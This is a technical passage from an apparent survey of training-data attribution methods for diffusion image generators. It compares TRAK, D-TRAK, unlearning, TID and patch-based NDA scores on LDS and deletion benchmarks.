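$$\bar g(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{g_t(x_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} g_j(x_i)^2}}$$

Suppose an image's gradient is (10, 0) at one timestep and (0, 1) at another. The plain average is (5, 0.5), so the second timestep has little influence. Applying the formula to each entry separately gives (0.5, 0.5). The formula helps less when both timesteps affect the same entry, because both gradients are divided by the same number and the larger one still dominates.

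The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-2, normalising raised the LDS for DAS from 20.0 to 21.2 percent with 10 timesteps and from 30.6 to 30.9 percent with 1,000. The corresponding increases for D-TRAK were from 16.2 to 17.1 percent and from 23.9 to 24.1 percent. D-TRAK's insensitivity to the choice of timesteps suggests that these two methods need the correction least. TRAK has more to gain, and a fairer test would rescale each timestep's loss gradient by its own length.

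## Which scores best predict effects on a single generated image

TRAK and its variants take far more computation than comparing images directly, so they are worth using only if they predict the results of retraining noticeably better. Zheng and colleagues compared the two families in 2023, and later studies reuse many of their baselines. The table shows the LDS they measured for generated images, in percent. Where a cell has two values, the first uses gradients averaged over 10 timesteps and the second uses gradients averaged over 100.

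| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel cosine | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| CLIP cosine | 1.69 | 8.66 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.24 / 1.82 | 4.50 / 10.71 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.40 / 1.85 | 4.07 / 10.23 |
| TRAK | 2.20 / 10.33 | 7.78 / 20.02 |
| D-TRAK | 11.05 / 16.11 | 24.16 / 26.53 |

With 100 timesteps, the gradient methods that use a kernel predict these effects much better than the other methods. For two models trained on random halves of ArtBench-2, D-TRAK's score corresponds to picking the one with the higher loss on the image about 59 times in 100, compared with about 53 for CLIP similarity and about 51 for pixel similarity.

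With 10 timesteps, TRAK loses its advantage. On ArtBench-2, it performs about as well as CLIP, given standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, its results are indistinguishable from those of pixel similarity, even though TRAK requires half a million gradient computations on the training images. Gradient cosine does worse than both.

Gradients alone are therefore not enough. TRAK is essentially the gradient dot product with a kernel correction, so the table shows what each part contributes. On CIFAR-10, the dot product with 10 timesteps scores 1.40. More timesteps alone raise this to 1.85 and the kernel alone raises it to 2.20, but the two together raise it to 10.33. One plausible reason is that the inverse kernel magnifies gradient directions that few training images share. With only 10 timesteps, much of the gradient in those directions may be sampling noise, which the kernel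 also magnifies. D-TRAK is the exception, since with 10 timesteps it already matches or beats TRAK with 100.

Other refinements of the dot product matter less. Relative and renormalised influence, computed with TRAK's kernel, scored 19.8 and 19.9 on ArtBench-2, about the same as TRAK. TracInCP, which averages gradient dot products over several models saved during training, scored 13.9 on ArtBench-2 without a kernel, but only 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

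The best similarity score also depends on the images. CLIP similarity does three times as well as pixel similarity on artworks but slightly worse on CIFAR-10, perhaps because CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel photographs contain little detail for CLIP to use.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated each image's influence by training up to 512 models on random halves of the data. For each training image, they compared the average loss of the models that had trained on it with the average for those that had not. D-TRAK beat this method too. 512 noisy measurements can't estimate 5,000 separate effects very well, and a gradient method gets information about every image from a single model.

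### Why the LDS may understate similarity

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, object that embedding similarities do not meet the LDS's assumption that scores are additive. A cosine does not estimate an effect, so there is no reason to expect a sum of cosines to estimate one.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 training images affect the query equally and the rest have no effect. A similarity score gives those 50 images 0.9 each and gives the others values scattered around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ranking is perfect, since all 50 rank above the rest. But when we add up the scores over random halves of the training set, the sums have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true effect, because the 4,950 irrelevant images are so numerous that they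 cause most of the variation in the sums.

A removal test avoids this problem because it uses only the top of the ranking. In the one that Zheng and colleagues ran, deleting the top 1,000 images left this median CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures:

| Dataset | After TRAK's deletions | After D-TRAK's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

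On every dataset, deleting the training images D-TRAK selected changed the generated pictures more than deleting random ones, and pixel distances showed the same result. The test included no other rankings, so it doesn't show whether deleting the 1,000 most similar images would have worked as well.

### Tuning embeddings to find exemplars

Wang, Efros and colleagues built their exemplar test to compare embeddings. They mixed each exemplar with a million pictures from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, and measured the share of exemplars that appeared in the top ten matches. Chance is about one in 100,000. Ready-made networks scored between 0.19 and 0.55 for objects and between 0.17 and 0.23 for artistic styles, so searching by resemblance finds a fine-tuned exemplar surprisingly often. Two specialised networks, one for detecting copies and one for describing artistic style,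 did worse than general-purpose ones such as CLIP and DINO (an image network that learns without labels or captions), and the style network did worse even on styles.

Wang, Efros and colleagues then tuned the embeddings for attribution. They left each network unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of it, with one version for exemplars and another for generated images. Write $t_i$ for the resulting embedding of exemplar $i$ and $s_j$ for that of an image generated after fine-tuning on exemplar $j$. Training minimises

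$$-\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(t_i\cdot s_j)}$$

together with the same expression with the roles of $t$ and $s$ exchanged. The loss is low when every exemplar lies closer to its own offspring than to anyone else's. The wrong answers in the sum all come from other exemplars. Had they come from LAION, the layer could have learned to tell one image collection from another instead of learning attribution.

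Tuning improved almost every network, including on object classes and painters it had not covered, and CLIP improved a lot. Images that changed the medium remained hard to attribute. For a charcoal drawing of a bird, both charcoal drawings and photographs of birds are reasonable answers.

They also turned similarities into percentage shares. An ordinary softmax gave nearly every training image the same tiny share, because cosines vary so little. GMValuator's formula has the same weakness. Their remedy is

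$$\text{share}_i\ \propto\ \max\!\big(0,\ e^{(s_i-s_{\max})/T}-c\big)$$

where $s_i$ is now the similarity of training image $i$ to the query and $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity. They fit the temperature $T$ and the cut-off $c$ to the exemplar data. A small $T$ spreads the shares out, and $c$ sets the share of distant images to exactly zero. The target in this fit gives the exemplars all the credit and the rest of the training data none. The shares therefore estimate the probability that an image was the exemplar, which is a poor basis for dividing royalties among the millions of pictures that taught the model to draw in the first place.

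### Unlearning the query image

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues estimate which training images influenced a generated image by making the model forget the generated image and checking which training images it then denoises worse. This takes only one round of forgetting. Making the model forget a training image and checking how well it still denoises the generated image would also estimate influence, but would take a separate round for every training image.

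Forgetting means raising the loss on the query without damaging everything else. The update is

$$\theta' = \theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, another stand-in for the Hessian. They keep only its diagonal, which leaves one number per parameter. The update moves parameters that matter to the training data very little and others more freely. Each training image's score is the rise in its own loss:

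$$\tau_i = L(x_i;\theta')-L(x_i;\theta)\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)$$

The approximation on the right holds for small steps and is an influence function with a diagonal curvature matrix. Influence functions are symmetric between the query and the training image, so their roles can be reversed. The method improves on the approximation by measuring the actual change in loss. It also updates only a small set of weights in the layers that connect the text prompt to the image.

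To test it, they used a text-to-image model trained on MS-COCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. For each of 110 generated images and each of twelve methods, they deleted the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked training images and retrained from scratch, which took nearly 4,000 training runs. The table gives the rise in loss on the generated image, in thousandths, and the CLIP similarity between the images generated before and after retraining, where lower means a bigger change.

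| Ranking | Loss rise, 500 deleted | Loss rise, 4,000 deleted | CLIP similarity, 4,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| Pixel | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| CLIP | 4.2 | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, tuned on exemplars | 4.4 | 6.9 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| DINO, tuned on exemplars | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning the query | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

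Unlearning and D-TRAK are equally good here, given standard errors of about 0.3 on the larger losses. D-TRAK changed the pixels more than unlearning did. After 4,000 deletions, the mean squared difference between old and new pictures was 0.078 for D-TRAK, 0.061 for unlearning, 0.059 for DINO and 0.040 for random deletion.

DINO did surprisingly well, given that it had no access to the generator. Deleting TRAK's top 500 training images raised the loss more than deleting DINO's, but with 4,000 deletions DINO's choices raised it more and changed the generated image much more. Redundancy may explain the reversal. TRAK discounts training images that resemble one another, so its list can leave out part of a cluster, and the remaining images can then have the same effect on the model. DINO ranks the whole cluster near the top, so a long enough list removes all of it. If this explanation is right,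 similarity should work best when the training set contains few enough lookalikes for the list to include nearly all of them.

The TRAK result also supports Lin and colleagues' complaint that diffusion loss is a poor guide to visible change. Deleting 4,000 training examples selected using TRAK raised the loss twice as much as random deletion, but the generated images changed hardly any more.

When Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues pushed up the loss on the query without using the Fisher matrix, deleting the top 4,000 images in the resulting ranking raised the loss by 0.0035, exactly as much as random deletion. To first order, this version ranks images by the plain dot product of gradients. Adding even a crude, diagonal curvature correction turned a ranking no better than random into one of the best, which is consistent with the LDS benchmark.

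### Why exemplars favour resemblance

Tuning CLIP on exemplars made it much better at finding exemplars. The improvement barely carried over to the deletion test, where tuning added 0.0005 to the loss at 4,000 deletions for CLIP and nothing for DINO. This suggests that the two tests measure different kinds of influence.

The methods also rank differently across the tests. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues ran a smaller exemplar test with 20 fine-tuned models and 400 query images. For objects, unlearning only matched the tuned embeddings, and D-TRAK did worse than the embeddings even though it had clearly beaten them in the deletion test. Wang and colleagues suspect that D-TRAK's approximations are less accurate for a model as large as Stable Diffusion, which may well be part of the reason.

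The design of the exemplar test probably contributes too. Fine-tuning gives the exemplar unusually strong influence, and only the exemplar counts as correct. If the model's ability to draw a cat in watercolour comes mostly from watercolours in LAION, a method that ranks those pictures first may be right about their influence but would still fail the test.

The exemplar is also easy to find because a million random web pictures contain few that look like one particular cat, so a method doesn't have to distinguish between close candidates. But in a deletion test on MS-COCO, the methods have to choose among hundreds of photographs of much the same scene. The object exemplars also come from ImageNet, which DINO was trained on. Wang, Efros and colleagues themselves credit this overlap for the strong results of ImageNet-trained networks on objects.

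Similarity scores are less predictive when the exemplar is a style. Unlearning clearly beat the tuned embeddings there, and D-TRAK came second. According to Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, an embedding sometimes leaves it unclear whether a picture of a river in Sisley's style should be attributed to Sisley's paintings or to pictures of rivers. Artists who hope to be paid for their style would therefore do badly if payments were based on embeddings, which take less compute than unlearning.

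Exemplar recovery is a fair test of whether a method can identify the picture a model was customised on, but it deserves less weight than deletion as evidence about ordinary training data. Wang, Efros and colleagues found a reason for caution when they fine-tuned models on sets of unrelated photographs. An embedding's score on single exemplars predicted its score on sets of 10 or 100 quite well, but much less well on sets of 1,000.

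### Two methods from 2026

Serrà and colleagues redesigned unlearning in a method they call MUCS. Instead of using a Fisher matrix to protect the model's other knowledge, they keep training on the original data while pushing up the loss on the query. The program minimises

$$L(\text{training images};\theta')\;-\;0.2\,\min\!\big(L(q;\theta'),\,L_{\text{null}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained network. The cap removes any incentive to make the query worse than noise, and the program stops once the query's loss reaches 95 percent of it. Easy and stubborn pictures therefore get different amounts of unlearning.

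They also changed the score. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be a training image's loss before and after unlearning, for one noise level and one noise draw. The score is the average over 100 such pairs of

$$\frac{L_2-L_1}{L_2+L_1}$$

A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Plain subtraction would score them equally. The program uses the same 100 noise draws for both models and every training image. On MS-COCO, sharing the noise mattered more than any other choice. Drawing fresh noise each time lowered the average result in the removal test from 0.757 to about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, while using plain subtraction lowered it only to about 0.71. Diffusion losses vary so much with the noise that two independent draws can hide the small effect of unlearning.

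Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, carried the shared noise over to gradients. Their method, TID, starts from nearly the same quantity as DAS, the squared change in the model's prediction around the query after removing a training image. It estimates this as

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big(g_q^\top G^{-1}g_i\big)^2\Big]$$

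Here $g_q$ and $g_i$ are gradients of the sum of the network's output values, computed for the query and the training image with the same noise at the same noise level. The curvature matrix $G$ has the K-FAC form, so TID doesn't need random projection. The program rescales the gradients so that large ones don't dominate. TID squares the effect, so its scores, like those of DAS, don't distinguish helpful images from harmful ones.

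Liu and colleagues compared all these methods using Serrà and colleagues' removal test. The first three columns average four measures of image similarity, and the last column uses CLIP similarity alone. Standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.04.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS-COCO | MS-COCO, CLIP measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| DINOv2 | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 | 0.811 |
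| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 0.788 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench, the similarity scores are far behind. On MS-COCO, however, DINOv2, a later version of DINO, matches DAS and MUCS on average. DINOv2 scores highest when CLIP is used to measure the change, though its lead over TID is within the error. CLIP's high score there could be circular, since CLIP was used both to choose the images and to measure the change, but that does not explain why DINOv2 does equally well. Serrà and colleagues found the same pattern. Their method, MUCS, beat every baseline on every dataset and measure except CLIP similarity on MS-COCO, where CLIP and DINOv2 both scored about 0.77 and MUCS scored 0.72.

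The size of the deletions may explain some of this. Each method deletes 2 percent of the training set per query. On MS-COCO, that is about 2,400 photographs, probably enough to remove most pictures of a narrow subject such as skateboarding. On CIFAR-10, it is 1,000 images, but each class contains 5,000, so at least 4,000 horses remain even if every deleted image is a horse. This explanation fits the fact that DINO gained on TRAK as the list of deleted images grew from 500 to 4,000.

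The test also puts similarity methods at a disadvantage. Lists for different queries overlap more for some methods than for others, so the methods delete different amounts of data in total. On ArtBench, CLIP deleted 21 percent of the training set, TID 29 percent and the random control 33 percent, so CLIP had to beat a control that deleted about 1.5 times as many images. This can't be the main reason for the gap, though, because on CIFAR-10 DINOv2 and DAS deleted almost the same number of images, about 13,700, and DAS still scored 0.13 higher.

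The original DINO, a stronger similarity baseline, might have narrowed the gap further, but neither 2026 study included it. In tests by Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, it did much better than DINOv2. After 4,000 deletions, loss rose by 0.0081 with the original DINO and 0.0063 with DINOv2.

Serrà and colleagues also tested the earlier unlearning method, which scored near chance on all three datasets, from 0.51 to 0.55. This contradicts its inventors' results so sharply that the method probably did not transfer, so I would not use these figures to judge the original method. Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings on CIFAR-10, where the generator takes no text prompt and so lacks the layers in which the method had worked best. The top images for two different queries also overlapped by 26 to 40 percent, far more than for most other methods, which suggests that it was finding images the model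 forgets easily regardless of the query.

After TID's deletions, the new pictures were on average 16 to 19 percent less similar to the originals, compared with 2 to 3 percent after random deletion, so a score near 0.9 doesn't mean that deletion transformed the picture. The score also rises with the number of images deleted, so it applies only to the number used in that test.

### What made the difference in TID

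Liu and colleagues changed one part of TID at a time and repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| TID | 0.835 |
| Gradient of the squared output, as in D-TRAK | 0.814 |
| Gradient of the diffusion loss, as in TRAK | 0.757 |
| Separate noise for each image | 0.758 |
| Gradients not rescaled | 0.783 |
| Curvature estimated as in K-FAC influence | 0.792 |
| With DAS's corrections for prediction error and rare images | 0.838 |

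The second and third rows are relevant to the D-TRAK puzzle. TID uses no random projection, yet the gradient of the diffusion loss still did worse than D-TRAK's theoretically unjustified substitute, so projection alone cannot explain the loss gradient's poor performance. This evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from a removal test, while the puzzle arose in the LDS, where K-FAC influence with the loss gradient had done better than D-TRAK. Still, the choice of function to differentiate seems to matter at least as much as the curvature approximation.

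In the last row, the corrections that make DAS more faithful to its derivation changed the result by less than the experimental error.

### Turning influence into a fast search

The accurate methods are slow. When Serrà and colleagues ran them on one high-end GPU, MUCS took 23 to 57 minutes per query, depending on the dataset, and D-TRAK and DAS took 36 to 114 minutes. CLIP took less than half a minute. A developer can compute the training gradients for DAS once and reuse them, after which each query takes a fraction of a second, but MUCS has to unlearn each query separately.

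*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes doing most of this computation in advance. The method first runs the unlearning procedure of Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues on a collection of examples, then trains an embedding so that its similarities reproduce the unlearning scores. Attribution then becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. CLIP similarity is used in the same way, but this embedding is trained on a particular generator's behaviour, so the objection that a similarity ranking is the same for every model no longer applies.

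Liu and colleagues built a similar embedding, TIDE, with TID as the teacher. They point out that unlearning scores require a separate run for each example, which limits how many pairs an embedding can learn from. TID needs only one gradient computation per image to score every pair in a batch of 128 images. TIDE compresses the generator's internal activations to 768 numbers. Its training puts most weight on the order of the top-ranked images, because those are the ones people use.

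For generated queries, TIDE's rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89. In the removal test, TIDE scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than TID but within the error. It scored 0.850 on ArtBench and 0.748 on MS-COCO, both a few points below TID. Once the training embeddings are stored, a query takes milliseconds, less time than generating the image. A developer has to train a new embedding for each model and dataset.

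Plain similarity may still be worth adding to a slower method. Serrà and colleagues combined the rankings from MUCS with those from CLIP, DINOv2 and the similarity of prompts or labels. On MS-COCO, the average score rose from 0.757 to 0.801. On CIFAR-10, where similarity is weak, the same combination lowered the average from 0.897 to 0.713. A developer would first have to run a removal test to find out whether adding similarity helps on her dataset.

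## Patch similarity derived from the ideal denoiser

Pixel and CLIP similarity have no connection to how a diffusion model learns, so it is hard to explain why either does well or badly. Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA), the patch-based method of Zhao and colleagues, also ranks training images by similarity without running the generator, but it derives its similarity measure from the diffusion loss.

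### The ideal denoiser

The perfect denoiser described earlier, also called the ideal denoiser, outputs a weighted average of the training images. The weights are a softmax over negative squared pixel distances, which follows from Bayes' rule. If all training images are equally likely beforehand and the noise is Gaussian, each weight is the probability that the noised image came from that training image. The weighted average then minimizes the expected squared error.

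Images of a single pixel make the weights easy to follow. Let the training set be three such images with values −1, 0 and 1, and let the noised value be 0.6:

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Weight on −1 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Denoiser's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (heavy noise) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 (light noise) | 0.00000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 | 1.00 |

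Under heavy noise, an observed value of 0.6 could have come from any of the three training images, so the denoiser's guess stays fairly close to their average. Under light noise, the 0.6 almost certainly came from the image with value 1. The formula assigns zero probability to a clean value of 0.6 because no training image has that value.

The ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the mechanism as positive feedback. When a sample drifts toward one training image, the weight on that image rises, which pulls the sample even closer.

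Trained networks differ from the ideal denoiser mostly at low noise. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added noise to CIFAR-10 images from outside the training set and denoised them in one step. Under light noise, a trained network returned an image close to the original, while the ideal denoiser returned the nearest training image. Under heavy noise, the two gave similar results.

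### Locality and translation equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli explain the difference by two restrictions that convolutional networks place on the denoiser. Locality means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. They worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. Its guess at pixel $p$ is

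$$\hat x_p(x_t)=\sum_u w_{p,u}\,u_0,\qquad w_{p,u}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t[p]-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

where $x_t[p]$ is the patch of the noised image around $p$, $u$ runs over every patch at every position in every training image, and $u_0$ is the pixel at the centre of $u$. For each pixel $p$, the weights add up to 1. The formula has the same form as before, with patches in place of whole images.

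An equivariant denoiser without the locality restriction could only produce shifted copies of training images. With locality but not equivariance, it could combine the left side of one training image with the right side of another, but it would have to keep every patch in its original position. With both restrictions, it can put any patch anywhere, as long as neighbouring patches fit together.

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches are three pixels square. Every generated pixel is black or white and matches the majority of the nine pixels in its patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, since six of the nine pixels around any point share its colour, but stripes one pixel wide do not. Two training images can therefore produce a very large number of new ones.

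To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli generated pictures from the same starting noise with the formula and with trained convolutional networks, then compared them pixel by pixel. The median $r^2$, the share of variance that the formula explains, was around 0.9 or higher on CIFAR-10, small pictures of celebrity faces and two other datasets. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The formula has one adjustable setting, the patch size at each noise level, which they calibrated on the trained networks.

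The patch theory fits less closely for networks with attention layers, which let each part of an image use information from every other part. On a public CIFAR-10 model with attention, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Zhao and colleagues tested models that use Ho and colleagues' original design, which includes attention, so the theory describes those models only in part.

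Lukoianov and colleagues dispute the cause of locality, arguing that networks learn it from correlations between pixels in the training data. On centred faces, they found that the output at one eye depends on the input at the other, which a compact patch cannot capture. A linear filter computed from the dataset's pixel correlations matched trained networks better than the earlier patch formulas. The best match came from putting patch shapes derived from those correlations into Kamb and Ganguli's formula. For attribution, the shape of the patches matters more than why they work, and this result suggests that square patches are a crude choice.

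### How NDA scores a training image

NDA uses the patch formula to rank training images. For each patch of the query image, it scores how well every patch of every training image matches at a given noise level. It then keeps the 100 highest-scoring patches in each training image and adds up their scores over locations and over timesteps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. It repeats the comparison at half resolution, after averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, and combines the scores from the two scales in a weighted sum.

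Unlike with a CLIP score, the user can also look up which patches produced a high score. For example, a photographer could see that an image ranked high because of a wheel or a patch of mane.

Zhao and colleagues chose the settings by measuring the LDS on real photographs that the models had not trained on. On CIFAR-2, the best patch width grew with the noise, from 5 pixels at timestep 100, through 7 and 9, to 21 at timesteps 400 and 500. A patch 21 pixels wide covers 43 percent of a 32-by-32 image.

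The formula explains this growth. Suppose one training patch is the true source of a noised patch, and another differs from it by 0.5 in every colour value, on a scale from −1 to 1. At timestep 500, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.08, the true source typically gets only 2.2 times the weight of the other patch if the patches are 5 pixels square. With patches 21 pixels square, the ratio is over a million, because many more pixels contribute evidence.

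No patch size gave much signal at timesteps of 600 and above. Including those timesteps lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 by about half a point, and on faces the score stopped improving at around timesteps 400 to 500. NDA therefore leaves out much of the stage at which a picture's composition forms, including the steps where the horse in Georgiev et al. emerged. It may miss training images that influenced only the layout.

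Keeping 100 patches per image worked best among values from 1 to 500. Combining the two scales also helped, mainly at low noise.

### Computing the distances

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 patch positions, so one query involves about 52 billion pairs of patches. The program handles them with an identity:

$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2-2\,a\cdot b+\|b\|^2$$

The first and last terms each depend on a single patch. The middle term is a dot product. Computing it at every position in a training image is a convolution with the query patch, and graphics processors perform convolutions quickly.

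Convolution mainly saves memory. Storing every 21×21-pixel patch of the CIFAR-10 training set would take 271 gigabytes at four bytes per value. The convolution stores only one number per position, or 205 megabytes for each query patch, and the program can process as many query patches at once as memory allows.

With the patch sizes that worked best on CIFAR-2, NDA's full-resolution pass still takes about 160 trillion multiplications per CIFAR-10 query, roughly a million times as many as plain pixel similarity. A high-end graphics processor should finish this in under a minute, but the search has to run again for every query, whereas TRAK and D-TRAK can reuse stored training gradients. NDA is therefore most attractive when there are few queries.

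### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested NDA on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, using the same query images. The table gives the LDS for generated images, in percent. The rows for 100 timesteps come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel cosine | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| CLIP cosine | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| NDA | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| TRAK, 10 timesteps | 5.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
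| TRAK, 100 timesteps | 15.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | 25.7 | 16.1 | 21.5 |

NDA scores about three times as high as pixel cosine on every dataset, although both use only pixels. It also comes within three or four points of D-TRAK with 10 timesteps, the version Zhao and colleagues compared it with, which takes less compute than the 100-timestep version. With 100 timesteps, D-TRAK leads by 8 to 10 points, and even TRAK matches or beats NDA. The Diffusion Attribution Score leads by even more. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version claims only that NDA beats the other tested methods that don't use the model's parameters or gradients, and the results are consistent with that.

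On held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, NDA came even closer to 10-timestep D-TRAK, scoring 24.9 percent against 26.8 percent. NDA's settings were chosen using these same photographs, so the generated images are the fairer test. Choosing the settings also required retrained models. Someone without access to a generator would have to hope that settings chosen on small photographs carry over.

In a removal test on 60 generated images, Zhao and colleagues deleted each method's top 1,000 training images and retrained. The median pixel distance between the old and new pictures and their CLIP similarity were as follows:

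| Ranking | Pixel distance, CIFAR-2 | Pixel distance, CelebA | CLIP similarity, CIFAR-2 | CLIP similarity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.68 | 10.30 | not given | not given |
| D-TRAK | 7.68 | 13.18 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| NDA | 8.43 | 14.38 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Deleting the training images NDA chose changed the generated pixels more than deleting D-TRAK's choices did, while D-TRAK's deletions lowered CLIP similarity slightly more. NDA compares pixels, so it may have an advantage when the outcome is also measured in pixels. The D-TRAK baseline also looks weak here, since D-TRAK's deletions lowered CLIP similarity further in Zheng and colleagues' own test on the same two datasets. Even so, deleting NDA's choices clearly affected the models more than deleting the images chosen by CLIP.

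### Why a method without the model does this well

Zhao and colleagues say NDA works because models trained on the same data generalise in similar ways. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that several different networks depart from the ideal denoiser in similar ways, and that averages of training patches reproduce much of this shared behaviour. If the dataset largely determines how a model generalises, the dataset alone provides a lot of information about influence.

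The similarity between models also creates a problem for attribution. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) reports that models often generate nearly identical images from the same noise, even when they were trained on separate parts of a dataset. In that case, other images can supply equivalent patches, and no single training image is essential. The patch formula accounts for exact copies, because identical patches split their weight, but an image with a high patch score may still be easy to replace.

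Some of NDA's lead over pixel cosine may come from its exponential weights rather than its use of patches. These weights push the scores of irrelevant images toward zero, which removes the noise that these images add to summed cosines in the LDS. Running the benchmark with the ideal denoiser's whole-image weights would separate the two effects.

The patches could also be improved. Niedoba and colleagues matched trained networks more closely by replacing all-or-nothing patches with learned weights that could vary from pixel to pixel, and by adding mirrored copies of the training images. Adding mirrored copies would be easy to try in NDA, whose test models were also trained on randomly mirrored images.

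### Prompts and compressed representations

Like pixel and CLIP similarity, NDA cannot distinguish a model that has memorised a picture from one that has not. It also ignores the prompt, which did not affect the tests because the CIFAR and CelebA models took no prompts. In a text-to-image model, a training image's caption can determine which prompts bring out the image's influence, so two images with identical patches but different captions may differ greatly in influence. Zhao and colleagues caution that the scores estimate influence and do not prove that a model used an image.

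The method also requires the training set. Artists who can't access a company's generator usually can't access its training data either, so NDA is mainly useful to them when the data are public.

Many current generators, including Stable Diffusion, denoise compressed encodings, and distances between encodings may mean something quite different from distances between pixels. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the ideal denoiser's whole-image weights on this kind of generator in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*. Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models, and the ideal solution has the same softmax form. Briq and colleagues divided 28,000 celebrity faces into 12 clusters, retrained the model without each cluster in turn, and measured which deletion changed a generated face most. To predict the result, they added up each cluster's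 weights along the path the trained model took from noise to image, so their score depends on the model.

The theoretically derived weights did not beat plain DINOv2 similarity with either of the two kinds of encoding tested. With encodings built from DINOv2, the weights picked the right cluster 48 percent of the time when the answers were averaged over five retraining seeds, compared with 52 percent for DINOv2 similarity, 33 percent for gradient similarity and 8 percent for chance. With the more common encodings, which are trained to reconstruct pixels, the weights were right 28 percent of the time and DINOv2 similarity 34 percent. Briq and colleagues conclude that distances are less meaningful in such encodings. The comparison between encodings is shaky, because the weights also scored only 30 percent with the DINOv2 encodings when the answers came from a single retraining run.

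Patch weights might do better than whole-image weights in compressed encodings, but the NDA experiments cover only pixels. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to generators that represent an image as a grid of discrete tokens, where the distance between two patches is the number of tokens that differ. The same kind of attribution score could use that count. Transformer-based generators are a harder case because their attention layers can draw on relevant context from anywhere in the image. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) compares this flexible selection of context with fixed selection rules at different noise levels, and the results will affect how well a method based on fixed square patches can work for these generators.

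## Why summed per-image scores can miss a group's effect

The scores compared so far rate training images one at a time, but people who want credit for a model's output have usually supplied many images. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin and colleagues call such a person or organisation a contributor. They ask how much each contributor affects a global property, a number that describes all of a model's outputs together, such as their average aesthetic score (a trained predictor's estimate of how pleasing people would find an image). An easy way to estimate this would be to score every training image and add up each contributor's scores. Lu and colleagues did this when they tested influence functions and TRAK on contributors, after averaging each training image's scores over many generated images.

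Adding up relies on an inference: the per-image scores are right, so their sum gives the group's effect. The inference needs five premises:

1. An estimate that holds for a small change in the training data also holds for a large removal.
2. Images do not interact, so deleting two together has the same effect as deleting each alone and adding the results.
3. The score measures the property of interest.
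4. Averaging scores over generated images gives the effect on a global property.
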